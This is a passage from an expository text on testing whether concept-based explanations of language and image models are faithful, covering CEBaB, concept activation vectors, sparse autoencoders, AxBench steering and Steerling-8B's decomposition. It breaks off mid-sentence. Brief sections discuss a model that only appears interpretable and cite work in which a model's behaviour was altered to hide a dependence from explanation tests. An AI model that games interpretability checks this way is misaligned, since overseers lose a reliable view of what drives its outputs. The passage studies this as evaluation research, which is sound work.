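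If the leakage is harmless for this purpose, people with explanations should be about as accurate on both kinds of pair; otherwise, their accuracy should drop when the hidden content changes. Someone who trusted the sport explanation would predict the same verdict for both applicants and be wrong about one of them. If the group without explanations did better on those pairs, the label would have worsened people's understanding of the model.

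## Whether the model uses its concepts as the explanation says

The explanation in the hiring example passed one test, because setting the man's sport score to zero lowered his total by exactly the stated 3.48. For many concept explanations, changing the concept doesn't change the output as predicted.

### An explanation as a prediction

A concept explanation is causally faithful if it correctly predicts what an intervention will do. In Steerling-8B, the concepts feed directly into the final multiplication and addition, so the predicted and observed changes agree by design. For concepts from the middle of an ordinary model, researchers have to intervene and compare the observed change with the predicted one.

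Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, illustrate such a check with the restaurant review "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." To add our own numbers, suppose a model predicts the reviewer's star rating, and an explanation states that the food added 1.2 stars, the decor added 0.5 and the service took away 0.8. Each number predicts what will happen if we delete that part of the review:

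| Deleted part | Predicted change | Observed change | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobster | −1.2 | −1.0 | 0.2 |
| Decor | −0.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Waiter | +0.8 | +0.9 | 0.1 |

The average error over n interventions is

error = (|observed₁ − predicted₁| + … + |observedₙ − predictedₙ|) / n

which is 0.27 stars here. Whether that is good depends on the alternative. An "explanation" that always predicts no change would have an average error of 0.63, so this one is clearly better than nothing. But it also names the decor as a reason for the rating when the decor played no part, and the average hides this mistake.

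### Information that the model holds but doesn't use

A probe can find a concept that has no effect on the output. Suppose the model's hidden state has three entries, for food, service and whether the meal took place at a weekend, and the next layer computes

score = 2 × food + 1 × service + 0 × weekend

A probe that reads the third entry will identify weekend meals perfectly, but changing that entry never changes the score. Real models can hold unused information like this because training rewards good predictions and does little to remove harmless details. Madsen and colleagues cite experiments in which probes found features in the token embeddings that the model didn't use. In others, linear probes recovered information even from randomised embeddings.

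Steering is an intervention, but its success shows only that the model *can* respond to a concept. Suppose a "politeness" value has no effect on a later layer until it exceeds 5, after which the layer adds three times the excess to the score. If politeness in real reviews lies between 0 and 1, removing it from a real review doesn't change the score. Yet steering by setting it to 10 raises the score by 15. To find out whether the model normally relies on politeness, the researcher has to start from ordinary reviews and change the value by amounts that occur in them.

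Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found that in real models the directions that detect a concept are often not the ones that affect the output. They sampled 100 sparse autoencoder directions from every layer of two Gemma 2 models, small language models from Google. One direction in an early layer responded to the word "primary". Strengthening it moderately had no visible effect, and strengthening it a lot made the model repeat the word "school". A direction in a later layer made the model write about a girl's hair, but the tokens that activated it most were not words for hair. Directions in the first half of each model mostly detected patterns in the input, those in the last third mostly affected the output, and few directions did both.

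### Concept activation vectors and random concepts

The concept activation vectors of Kim and colleagues were an early attempt to measure whether a network uses a concept. To get a direction v for "striped", they train a linear classifier to separate the hidden states of striped photographs from those of random ones, and scale the result to length 1. For each zebra photograph, they then calculate the gradient of the zebra logit with respect to the hidden state and multiply it by v:

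sensitivity = gradient · v

The score is the share of zebra photographs with a sensitivity above zero.

For example, let v be (0.8, 0.6). If the gradient for one photograph is (0.6, −0.2), its sensitivity is 0.48 − 0.12 = 0.36, so a small step towards "striped" would raise the zebra logit. If the gradient for another is (0.1, −0.5), its sensitivity is −0.22, and the same step would lower the logit. If 80 of 100 photographs have positive sensitivities, the score is 0.8.

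The score ignores how large the sensitivities are, so a concept with a tiny effect on every photograph gets a perfect 1. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021), a paper about attacks on such tools, describes a variant that averages the sensitivities instead.

A more serious difficulty is that any set of photographs, even a meaningless one, yields a direction. If the layers after the chosen one are linear, the gradient is the same for every photograph. Every direction then scores exactly 0 or 1, and a random one has an even chance of scoring 1. Kim and colleagues therefore train the classifier many times, typically 500, with new random photographs each time. They accept a concept only if a t-test shows that its average score differs from 0.5, and they halve the usual significance threshold because they make two comparisons.

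However, all 500 runs use the same striped photographs, so an arbitrary collection of photographs might also produce consistent scores. The 2021 paper describes a stricter test that compares the result for the concept with results for random images.

Passing either test shows that the network is sensitive to a direction, but not how much the output would change if the concept were absent. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, while a person who asks whether stripes mattered usually wants to know what the output would be without any stripes. Measuring the effect of removing a concept requires pairs of inputs that differ only in that concept.

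### CEBaB: reviews with one thing changed

To measure how much food affects a model's ratings of restaurant reviews, Abraham and colleagues asked crowd workers to rewrite real reviews. Restaurants with good food may also have good service, so comparing the model's ratings for existing reviews that praise the food with its ratings for those that criticise it would mix the two effects.

They took 2,299 reviews from OpenTable, a restaurant booking website. Workers edited what a review said about the food, service, ambiance or noise to make it positive or negative, or removed it, and kept everything else the same. This produced 15,089 texts, including the originals. Five workers then labelled the aspects of each text, and five gave it a star rating. For 99% of the edits, the majority label for the aspect matched what the editor had been asked to write.

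The researchers trained several language models to predict the star ratings and ran them on the original and rewritten reviews. For BERT, a small model from Google, changing an aspect from negative to positive had these average effects:

| Aspect | Effect on people's ratings | Effect on BERT's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

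A faithful explanation of BERT has to match the right-hand column. An explanation based on how much service matters to people would sound sensible but underestimate the effect of service on BERT by 0.44 stars.

BERT gives a probability for each of the five possible ratings, so both the observed and the predicted effects are lists of numbers. CEBaB's error measure is the distance between the two lists, averaged over all pairs of reviews. Abraham and colleagues calculate the distance in three ways, comparing the direction of the effects, their size, or both.

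Here is an invented example with three classes instead of five. Suppose a rewrite changes the probabilities of "bad", "average" and "good" by (0.5, 0.1, −0.6), and two explanations make different predictions:

| Predicted change | Error in direction (0 to 2) | Error in size | Error in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.25, 0.05, −0.30) | 0 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| (−0.5, −0.1, 0.6) | 2 | 0 | 1.57 |

The first prediction has the right direction but half the right size, while the second has the right size but the opposite direction. Comparing only sizes would make the second prediction look perfect.

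Abraham and colleagues compared six published methods with a simple baseline. To predict how the model's output will change when a review's food changes from good to bad, the baseline picks another real review that has bad food but is similar in other aspects, runs the model on it, and takes the difference between the two outputs. It uses no hidden states. For BERT, no method beat this baseline at predicting the direction or the size of the effects. Only two of the six methods matched the best result on any of the three measures. One was INLP, which trains a series of probes for a concept and deletes the directions they find. The other was a simple statistical model that predicts BERT's output from the aspect labels.

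The comparison favored the baseline, which knew which aspect would change and what it would change to, and had estimates of the review's other aspects. The method based on concept activation vectors used only the aspect itself, so it could not distinguish changing bad food to good food from removing any mention of food. These differences account for part of the other methods' error. But for a person who wants to know how BERT would react to a different review, finding a similar review still worked better than most of the methods that examined the model's hidden states.

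### Testing concepts that nobody labelled in advance

CEBaB requires concepts that people can name and edit. Other methods discover their own concepts, and their developers have tested them in so many ways that the results are hard to compare. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, a 2026 paper on image models, Kumar and Ahuja first evaluated the tests themselves.

They reasoned that a good measure should give a perfect score to a perfect explanation and worse scores as the explanation becomes more random. For the perfect explanation, they used the weights of the model's own final layer. They then replaced the importance of each concept with a random number, and finally replaced the concepts too. The table shows how much probability ended up on the wrong classes when each measure tried to rebuild the model's output from the explanation, with 0 as the best possible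 score:

| Measure | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
| SURF (Kumar and Ahuja's own) | 0 | 0.862 | 0.883 |
| ICE-Eval | 0 | 0 | 0.882 |
| C-SHAP-Eval | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |

ICE-Eval never uses the importances, so it can't detect errors in them. C-SHAP-Eval trains an extra network with about a million parameters to map the concepts to the output. In the version shown here, this network did much better with random concepts than with the model's own. SURF just multiplies each concept's strength by its importance and adds the results, which is roughly what a person reading the explanation would do.

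Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF to rank seven methods that had each found five concepts per class in a network that recognises objects:

| Method | Probability on the wrong classes | Same top class as the model |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| C-SHAP | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 0.2% |

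The first four methods score almost equally well in the second column, but the first column shows that ICE, which usually identifies the right class, misplaces 63% of the probability. Even the sparse autoencoder misplaces nearly 20%, and MCD had a lower error than it did at recognising attributes of faces. SURF covers only the final layer, so the ranking may not hold for concepts from earlier layers. It also may not carry over to language models.

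Yu, Dalvi and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models*, tested discovered concepts in text classifiers by removing them. Their method, LACOAT, groups the hidden states of words and sentences from the training data into several hundred clusters and treats each cluster as a concept. To explain a prediction, it finds the tokens that mattered most and reports the clusters they belong to. For the test, the researchers averaged the hidden states in the most important cluster and subtracted the result from the final hidden state that the classifier uses for its prediction. As a control, they subtracted random vectors of the same length. These are the results for RoBERTa, a relative of BERT:

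| Task | Predictions changed by removing the concept | Predictions changed by random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 46.44% | 0.13% |
| Film reviews | 43.98% | 0.14% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 8.83% | 0.55% |

The concept vectors matter far more than random ones. Yu and colleagues conclude that the concept vectors are crucial to the model's decisions, and suggest that the third task draws on several concepts at once.

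The test doesn't show that the particular concept in an explanation mattered. For film reviews, 95% of RoBERTa's clusters in the last layer belonged almost entirely to positive or almost entirely to negative reviews. Subtracting the average of a positive cluster therefore removes much of what makes the state positive, whatever else the reviews in that cluster have in common. A random vector is also a weak control, because most directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions have little to do with the verdict. Subtracting the average of a different positive cluster would be more informative. If that changed just as many predictions, the explanation would have identified the verdict but not the reason for it.

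### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used artificial hidden states as a harder control. They built each state from about 20 of 3,200 known directions so that they could check whether an autoencoder found the right ones. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, all four autoencoder designs they tested reproduced about 71% of the variation in the states. But three of the designs found only 7 to 9% of the true directions, and the fourth found 43%. An autoencoder can therefore reproduce states fairly well without finding most of the directions they were built from.

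Nobody knows the true directions in a real language model, so for Gemma-2-2B the researchers compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which some parts stayed at or near their random starting values. If the usual tests detect real concepts, the ordinary autoencoders should score much higher on them.

One of these tests is causal. The researchers take a sentence about Paris and replace some of the autoencoder's values with values from a sentence about Tokyo. A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but leaves other facts alone, such as that people in Paris speak French. The score averages success at changing one fact and at preserving the others. For one common design, the results were:

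| Version of the autoencoder | Causal editing score |
|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.72–0.74 |
| Directions kept close to random starting points | 0.73, and up to 0.78 in one setting |
| Random encoder, trained directions | 0.63 |
| Random directions, trained encoder | 0.57–0.62 |

The second version also did about as well as the fully trained version on other tests. In one, a language model wrote labels for each version's directions, and another model used the labels to predict which texts would activate each direction. The predictions were right 88% of the time for the second version and 90% for the fully trained one.

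Madsen and colleagues cite this study to argue that post-hoc explanations are unreliable, and write that random baselines match trained autoencoders. That claim is too strong for causal editing, because the version that matched was only partly random. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, so a direction of length 1 could have a learned component of length up to 0.6. The versions with fully random parts scored at least 0.09 lower, which suggests that training contributes something.

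Still, 0.6 is a surprisingly high score for random directions. One likely reason is that the researchers train a mask to select which of the autoencoder's 73,728 directions to exchange. With so many candidates, some combination of random directions will often work. A good score then shows that training can find a combination that changes the country, but not that any single direction stands for "country". Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than of sparse autoencoders, and suggest that new designs should have to beat the random versions by a wide margin.

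### AxBench and the argument about steering

If a direction's label is "baseball", one natural prediction is that strengthening it will make the model write about baseball. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of prediction on a large scale in *AxBench*. They took 500 published autoencoder labels for each of two layers in two Gemma 2 models and tried to make the models write about each concept while following an unrelated instruction.

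A language model rated every answer from 0 to 2 for whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

The score is 0 if any rating is 0, so a fluent answer that ignores the concept scores 0. For each concept, the researchers chose the best steering strength on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half. They also measured how well each method detected the concept in text, using AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

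| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (retraining with a small set of extra weights) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (a direction trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average states | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder direction with the published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder direction chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
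| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear probe was among the best detectors and the worst steering methods, which is strong evidence that a direction that detects a concept doesn't necessarily control the output. The two autoencoder rows support the same conclusion, since using labelled examples to choose a better direction raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but didn't improve steering.

The success of prompting matters less for explanation than for a company choosing a tool, because a prompt can make a model write about baseball without revealing anything about its hidden states. The more important result here is that strengthening a labelled direction rarely had the effect people expected from its label. Wu and colleagues partly blame the labels, which a language model wrote and which often described single words rather than broader ideas.

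Arad and colleagues replied that AxBench had included many directions that only detect patterns in the input. They proposed testing each direction first. They strengthen it while the model continues the phrase "In my experience," and check whether the tokens it should promote become likely. In Gemma-2-9B, keeping only directions that passed this test improved the results:

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
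|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, as reported by Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Autoencoder, Arad and colleagues, all directions | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Autoencoder, Arad and colleagues, strictest filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Prompting, as reported by Wu and colleagues | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but their scores were already higher than AxBench's before they removed any directions, so the filter can't explain the whole difference. The filter alone raised the score by 86% in layer 20 and 21% in layer 31. It leaves out directions that don't steer well, so the result doesn't support explanations that mention those directions.

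Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, worked on the labels instead. They used posts from Stack Exchange, question-and-answer websites where people tag their own posts with topics such as "baseball". They looked for autoencoder directions that were active on posts with a given tag and inactive on others, and kept the 50 best matches for each forum. For several forums, steering with these directions was about as good as LoRA but still worse than prompting. On the rating for including the concept, it was mostly on par with prompting.

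The method also included a filter for directions that affect the output, but removing it made little difference. The results are the best evidence so far that a carefully chosen label can predict what an autoencoder direction does. But they cover only the 50 best matches, on popular topics, out of about 131,000 directions in each autoencoder, so we can't use them to estimate how often a typical label is right.

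Later work has tried to predict which directions will steer well. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that choosing the directions that most closely track a behaviour is not the best strategy, because an autoencoder may have split the concept across several similar directions. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) found that the arrangement of an autoencoder's directions partly predicts how much strengthening each one needs. The rank correlation was at most 0.55 in magnitude, and the signal weakened in deep layers. Researchers can use this to narrow the candidates, but they still have to intervene to find out what a direction does.

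### Interventions that create unfamiliar states

Any test that edits hidden states may produce a state that never occurs with real text. For example, every text about football is also about sport, so if researchers set "sport" to zero and leave "football" high, they create such a state. The output may then reflect how the model responds to an unnatural state rather than the normal role of "sport".

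Kumar and Ahuja consider tests that delete concepts unreliable for this reason. They also point out that it is unclear what value means "absent", since setting a concept to zero may leave part of it in place or disturb other concepts. They cite researchers who altered a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs to hide its dependence on a feature that it still used on realistic ones. Any test that relied on the unrealistic inputs would have missed this dependence.

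The steering experiments show milder versions of the problem. When Arad and colleagues strengthened the "hair" direction too much, the model wrote "hair" over and over. With every method in AxBench, the model's answers followed instructions less well as steering got stronger. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering a form of "controlled damage" but still value it as a way to check labels.

Rewriting the text, as in CEBaB, is the safest alternative because the model receives an ordinary review and computes its own hidden states. But rewriting requires a lot of human work, and it is impossible for a concept that people can't name or change separately. Borrowing values from another real input, as in the test with Paris and Tokyo, keeps each value realistic, though the combination may be new.

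Researchers who edit states directly can keep the edit small. Madsen and colleagues require changes to a concept to stay within the range observed in real text, which would rule out setting politeness to 10. Li and colleagues remove a concept with the smallest change that brings its activation to zero. For a direction v and a state h, this is

new h = h − (v · h / v · v) × v

In the example of the fans waiting for a late goal, h is (1.5, 2.0) and the sport vector v is (2.0, 1.0). Both v · h and v · v equal 5, so the formula subtracts the sport vector once and leaves (−0.5, 1.0).

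Autoencoders need a further precaution, because they never copy a state perfectly. If researchers change one direction and pass on the autoencoder's copy, they also delete everything the copy misses. Arad and colleagues describe an intervention that does this. Jørgensen and Hansen calculate the missing part first and add it back after the edit, so only the chosen direction changes.

SURF avoids unfamiliar states because it compares explanations with the model's output on ordinary images, but this means it can't separate concepts that always occur together. Zebras have both stripes and four legs, so an explanation based on the legs could reproduce the model's output on ordinary zebra photographs as well as one based on the stripes. Researchers would have to change one feature and leave the other alone to find out which the model uses.

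## How much of the behaviour labelled concepts account for

An explanation can be correct about every concept it names and still leave out most of what produced the output. Madsen and colleagues report a coverage score of 0.876 for Steerling-8B. This score includes concepts that had no labels during training, which outnumber the labelled ones by about three to one, so it doesn't measure how much of the output the labelled concepts account for on their own.

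### How Steerling-8B divides its hidden state

Steerling-8B is a *diffusion* language model, which means that it writes by filling in blanks, in blocks of 64 tokens, rather than strictly from left to right. Like an ordinary model, it computes a hidden state h for every position. Just before the final multiplication that gives the logits, a *concept module* splits this state into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε

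Here k̂ comes from the labelled concepts, û from unlabelled concepts that the model learns by itself, and ε is the residual. To compute k̂, a small network reads h and gives each labelled concept a score between 0 and 1. Each concept also has its own learned vector, and the module adds up these vectors in proportion to their scores:

k̂ = k₁K₁ + k₂K₂ + …

A second network does the same for the unlabelled concepts, which Guide Labs calls "discovered". Whatever remains is the residual, ε = h − k̂ − û. Because the final step only multiplies and adds, the logit for a token with row W splits in the same way:

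logit = k̂ · W + û · W + ε · W

The 33,732 labelled concepts are mostly topics, but they also include about 80 tones of writing, 38 kinds of demographic reference and 8 categories related to AI alignment. There are about 101,000 discovered concepts. During a second stage of training, Madsen and colleagues limited the module to the 32 strongest labelled and 128 strongest discovered concepts at each position, so at most 160 concepts contribute to a logit.

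### What the training rewards

Training minimises a weighted sum of four losses:

total = language loss + λ₁ × concept loss + λ₂ × reconstruction loss + λ₃ × independence loss

The *language loss* penalises wrong guesses about the blanked-out tokens.

The *concept loss* compares the concept scores with the labels from Atlas, the concept library described earlier. These labels apply to whole passages, so the module first combines a concept's scores at the blanked-out positions into the probability that the concept appears at least once. If "football" scores 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 at three positions, this probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. The loss doesn't depend on where the concept appears, so a model could satisfy it by activating "football" at a comma.

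The *reconstruction loss* trains the discovered concepts to reproduce whatever the correct labels leave unexplained. If K̂ is the sum of the vectors for the concepts that the labels say are present, the loss is

‖û − (h − K̂)‖²

The *independence loss* penalises correlation between k̂ and û to keep the discovered concepts from repeating information in the labelled ones. It can miss nonlinear dependence, as the earlier example of a channel and its square showed.

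Training also sets parts of the residual to zero at random, first at a rate of 10% and later 30%, which discourages the model from relying on it. But none of the four losses directly trains the labelled concepts to account for more of the output. If the labelled concepts explain little, the reconstruction loss trains the discovered concepts to account for the rest.

To limit leakage, Madsen and colleagues replaced the predicted labelled concepts with the correct ones during training, every time at the start, half the time by the end of the first stage, and never by the end of the second. This schedule makes sense because the model has to predict its own concepts when people use it, but it also means that the language loss could again encourage leakage late in training.

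### What a score of 0.876 means

Madsen and colleagues call their coverage measure *concept contribution*:

contribution = (|k̂ · W| + |û · W|) / (|k̂ · W| + |û · W| + |ε · W|)

Suppose the logit for "goal" is 3.0, made up as follows:

| Part | Adds to the logit | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled concepts | 0.5 | 17% |
| Discovered concepts | 2.0 | 67% |
| Residual | 0.5 | 17% |

The concept contribution is 2.5 / 3.0 = 0.83, but the labelled concepts supply only 0.17. The concept contribution would also be 0.83 if the labelled concepts supplied all of it and the discovered concepts supplied none.

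The absolute values can also hide cancellation. If the labelled concepts add 4.0 to the logit, the discovered ones subtract 4.0 and the residual adds 0.5, the score is 8.0 / 8.5 = 0.94, even though the two sets of concepts cancel out and the logit equals the residual's 0.5.

Steerling-8B scored 0.851 after its first stage of training, 0.876 after the second and 0.893 after further training to follow instructions. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), which announced the model's release in February, gives a figure of over 84%. These figures combine labelled and discovered concepts, so they are only upper limits on the labelled share, which could be far lower.

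The discovered concepts might count towards coverage if somebody could label them accurately. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) tried to name them from the tokens whose logits each concept raises most. This was easy for some concepts, such as British spellings, "you" in six languages, and broken Unicode characters.

It also compared the two groups on a coherence score calculated from the model's own numbers. Labelled concepts mostly scored between 0.35 and 0.45, and discovered ones between 0.20 and 0.30. A language model judge, shown the top tokens and labels, rated both groups about equally crisp, mostly 7 or 8 out of 10. These ratings are encouraging, but the labels came from the same tokens the judge saw, so a good match was likely. As with sparse autoencoders, a label added afterwards may not fully describe the concept.

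To save memory, Madsen and colleagues built the vectors for the discovered concepts from 256 underlying directions. Because there are about 101,000 vectors in this 256-dimensional space, many different combinations add up to the same û. The model picks one combination, but û alone is no reason to prefer it to the others.

### Why an exact sum proves little

Madsen and colleagues stress that the decomposition involves no approximation. This is true by definition, because the residual ε is whatever the concepts leave over. The three parts always add up to the original hidden state, even if the concepts are bad.

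Take the earlier sentence about fans waiting for a late goal, where h is (1.5, 2.0) and the row for "goal" is (1.2, 0.4). Suppose we pick an arbitrary vector, (7, −3), and label it "cookery":

| Part | Vector | Adds to "goal" |
|---|---|---|
| Cookery | (7.0, −3.0) | 7.2 |
| Residual | (−5.5, 5.0) | −4.6 |
| Whole state | (1.5, 2.0) | 2.6 |

The sum is exact, and the concept contribution is 7.2 / 11.8 = 0.61, even though the sentence is unrelated to cookery. A meaningless concept can therefore produce a respectable score.

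The same equations imply that we could delete the concept module from the finished model, send h straight to the final multiplication, and get the same output. An intervention can fail for a similar reason. If we set "cookery" to zero and let the model recalculate the residual, the residual becomes (1.5, 2.0) and the logit stays at 2.6. The logit changes by the predicted amount only if we hold the residual fixed.

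A more informative test is to remove the residual and measure how well the model performs with only the concepts. Guide Labs reported in February that this had only a small effect on several standard benchmarks. This is evidence that the labelled and discovered concepts together provide most of what the model needs for those tasks.

However, Madsen and colleagues decided against training a model with no residual because it made the model noticeably less capable. The company's earlier design, described in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), had no residual. The loss of capability doesn't contradict the benchmark results, because removing the residual from a finished model is different from training without one. But it suggests that the residual does something useful that those benchmarks don't measure. To isolate the effect of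 the labelled concepts, researchers would have to remove the discovered ones as well and run the benchmarks again.

Even a high labelled share would explain only the last step of the computation. The concept module has about 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters, and most of the rest are in the layers that compute h. We could know that "football" added 2.8 to the logit without knowing why "football" had a high score. The module also computes concept scores from a state that already contains all the information the model needs to choose the next token. A high "football" score could therefore be partly a result of the model already predicting "goal", rather than a reason for that prediction.

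Ismail and colleagues offer a partial answer by using integrated gradients, described earlier for token attribution, to estimate how much each word of the prompt raised a concept's score. This could show that "fans" activated "football", but not how the layers in between processed the word. Unlike the final sum, these scores are estimates that depend on the chosen baseline.

### Steering doesn't test the attribution

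Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* shows that Steerling-8B, given a generic prompt, will write about any of several topics when the developers strengthen the matching concept. This does not prove that the concepts also control the model's ordinary output, because steering changes a different part of the calculation from the one the attribution describes.

To steer towards a concept, the developers scale its vector to length 1, giving a direction e, and add a multiple of it to the hidden state at every blank position:

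new h = h + γe

They do this in every layer from a chosen one onwards. The later layers process the altered state and may activate other concepts as a result, but the attribution covers only the final multiplication. If adding "football" in a middle layer makes the model write about goalkeepers, the later layers may have caused most of that effect. The contribution of "football" to the final multiplication could be small, both in that text and in ordinary writing.

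Madsen and colleagues tested steering on 72 randomly chosen concepts. For each one, the model wrote 128 tokens, and a language model rated from 0 to 2 how strongly the concept was present and how good the writing was:

| Method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Concept described in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Steering, after first stage of training | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
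| Steering, after second stage | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

The first two rows also describe the model after its first stage. Steering made the concept more prominent than prompting did, but it produced worse writing.

After the first stage, the scores of roughly a third of the concepts stayed near zero throughout the text, however strongly the developers added those concepts' vectors. This is possible because the network that detects a concept and the vector that represents it in the output are separate parts of the model, and they had not been trained to work together in this way.

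In the second stage, the developers therefore trained the model to respond to steering. One loss rewarded a high score for the added concept, and another rewarded tokens typical of that concept. In a smaller trial, they compared the same training with and without these losses. Adding the losses raised the concept rating only from 1.208 to 1.244, but raised quality from 0.989 to 1.139. The training makes steering more useful, but it weakens steering as evidence about ordinary text, because the model has learned to respond to the intervention.

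When the developers tried to suppress a concept for academic publishing by subtracting its contributions from the logits, unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely, because the concept had been lowering their logits. The developers now subtract only the positive contributions. This is a sensible way to keep a topic out of the text, but it doesn't fully remove the concept, because the negative contributions remain.

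A better test of the attribution would change the text instead, as in the restaurant review experiment. Researchers could rewrite a football passage to be about chess and check whether the logits changed by about as much as the football and chess contributions predicted.

### Do the concepts improve as models grow?

Madsen and colleagues argue that larger models become easier to understand. They base this on four measures: concept contribution, the concept loss, the independence loss, and *known concept alignment*, the automatic 1-to-5 rating of concepts' top tokens described earlier. These are the results for Steerling-8B:

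| Measure | First stage | Second stage | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept contribution (higher is better) | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Alignment (higher is better) | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |

The concept loss is low, but a low loss is easy to achieve because nearly all of the 33,732 concepts are absent from any given passage. In a validation sample, Guide Labs' annotator model assigned about eight concepts to each passage. If eight is typical, a model that ignored the text and gave every concept a probability of 8 in 33,732 would have a loss of about 0.0022.

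Guide Labs' February AUROC of 96.2% is stronger evidence that the model detects its concepts, since guessing would give 50%. But a detector that found 90% of the concepts present and wrongly flagged 10% of the absent ones could have a similar AUROC. With eight concepts present, it would flag about seven correctly and 3,400 wrongly. Keeping only the 32 strongest concepts removes most of these false alarms, but the AUROC doesn't measure how many of those 32 are correct.

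To study scaling, Madsen and colleagues trained many smaller models, some of them diffusion models like Steerling-8B and others ordinary next-token predictors. All four measures improved with computing power in both families. For the diffusion models, computing power alone explained 50 to 75% of the variation in the measures. A second formula, which used model size and amount of training data separately, explained 88 to 94%. The researchers then used both formulas to predict Steerling-8B's results:

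| Measure | Predicted from computing power | Predicted from size and data | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept contribution | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Alignment | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |
| Independence loss | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |

The predictions for contribution are good, considering that Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much computing power as the largest runs in the sweep. The predictions for the independence loss are less good. Madsen and colleagues point out that Steerling-8B did better on this loss than the first formula predicted. But it did much worse than the second formula predicted, and the second formula fitted the small models more closely.

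Steerling-8B's own training also gives only mixed support to the claim that more computing power helps. During the first stage, concept contribution rose from 0.62 to 0.85, but alignment peaked near 4 in the first third and then fell, and the independence loss rose sharply in the last third. The developers blame that rise partly on a training schedule that blanked out too much of the text, and the second stage partly reversed it.

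The conclusion also depends on the measure. In December 2025, Ismail and colleagues measured concept detection with AUROC instead of the concept loss and reported that it stayed flat as models grew. Because concept contribution doesn't separate labelled from discovered concepts, its growth could come entirely from the discovered ones. Labelled concepts would then explain no more of a large model than of a small one.

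### What the concepts cost in performance

The best evidence that adding a concept module barely hurts performance comes from pairs of models with the same layers and training data, one with the module and one without. Ismail and colleagues compared such pairs at three sizes, in both families, on five benchmarks. The learning curves nearly overlapped, especially for the larger models.

Madsen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from their larger set of runs, describing the reduction in performance as a small, fixed offset. Their curves are hard to extrapolate, though, because the concept module has about 89% of the parameters in the smallest models. As the researchers acknowledge, this makes those models unusually inefficient and exaggerates how quickly performance improves with size. They still predicted a final loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, fairly close to the actual 2.72.

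Comparisons with other companies' models are less useful for estimating how much the concepts reduce performance. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, ahead of LLaMA2 7B at 48.2% but behind LLaMA3 8B at 60.0% and OLMo 2 7B at 67.3%. After training to follow instructions, it averaged 33.6% on a different set of six, compared with 55.4% for LLaMA3 8B. All these competitors used at least twice as much computing power, so we can't tell how much of the gaps is due to the concepts.

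### Could the model only look interpretable?

When Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, some readers on internet forums raised a broader objection. Training pushes the concept scores to match the labels, but a model might learn to produce the right scores while its output depends on something else. It would then only look interpretable.

The user adebayoj posted the announcement on Hacker News, a technology forum, and wrote about "our model" there. In reply to sceptics, adebayoj argued that the architecture and the losses ensure that the concept responsible for a passage can be identified. The final multiplication uses the concept vectors directly, so anyone can calculate what each one added.

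This answers part of the objection, because a concept with a large contribution does affect the final sum if the residual is held fixed. But the concept loss depends only on a concept's score, not on its contribution. "Football" could have a perfect score in every passage about football and a vector that hardly changes any logit, while the discovered concepts contributed most to the logits. The model would then pass the detection test and have a high concept contribution, but the objection would still be correct.

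The alignment measure is somewhat reassuring because it is based on the vectors rather than the scores. An average of 3.77 means that most concepts at least partly promote the tokens their labels suggest. Madsen and colleagues consider this notable because the original four losses don't reward it directly, though the later steering losses reward something close to it. But the rating doesn't measure how much a concept contributes to real text. The labelled share of the contribution would measure that, and it would be the most direct reply to the sceptics.

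### How many concepts people can use

One way to measure coverage without splitting logits is *completeness*, which Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2020. It is the share of a model's accuracy, above chance, that can be recovered from the concept scores alone:

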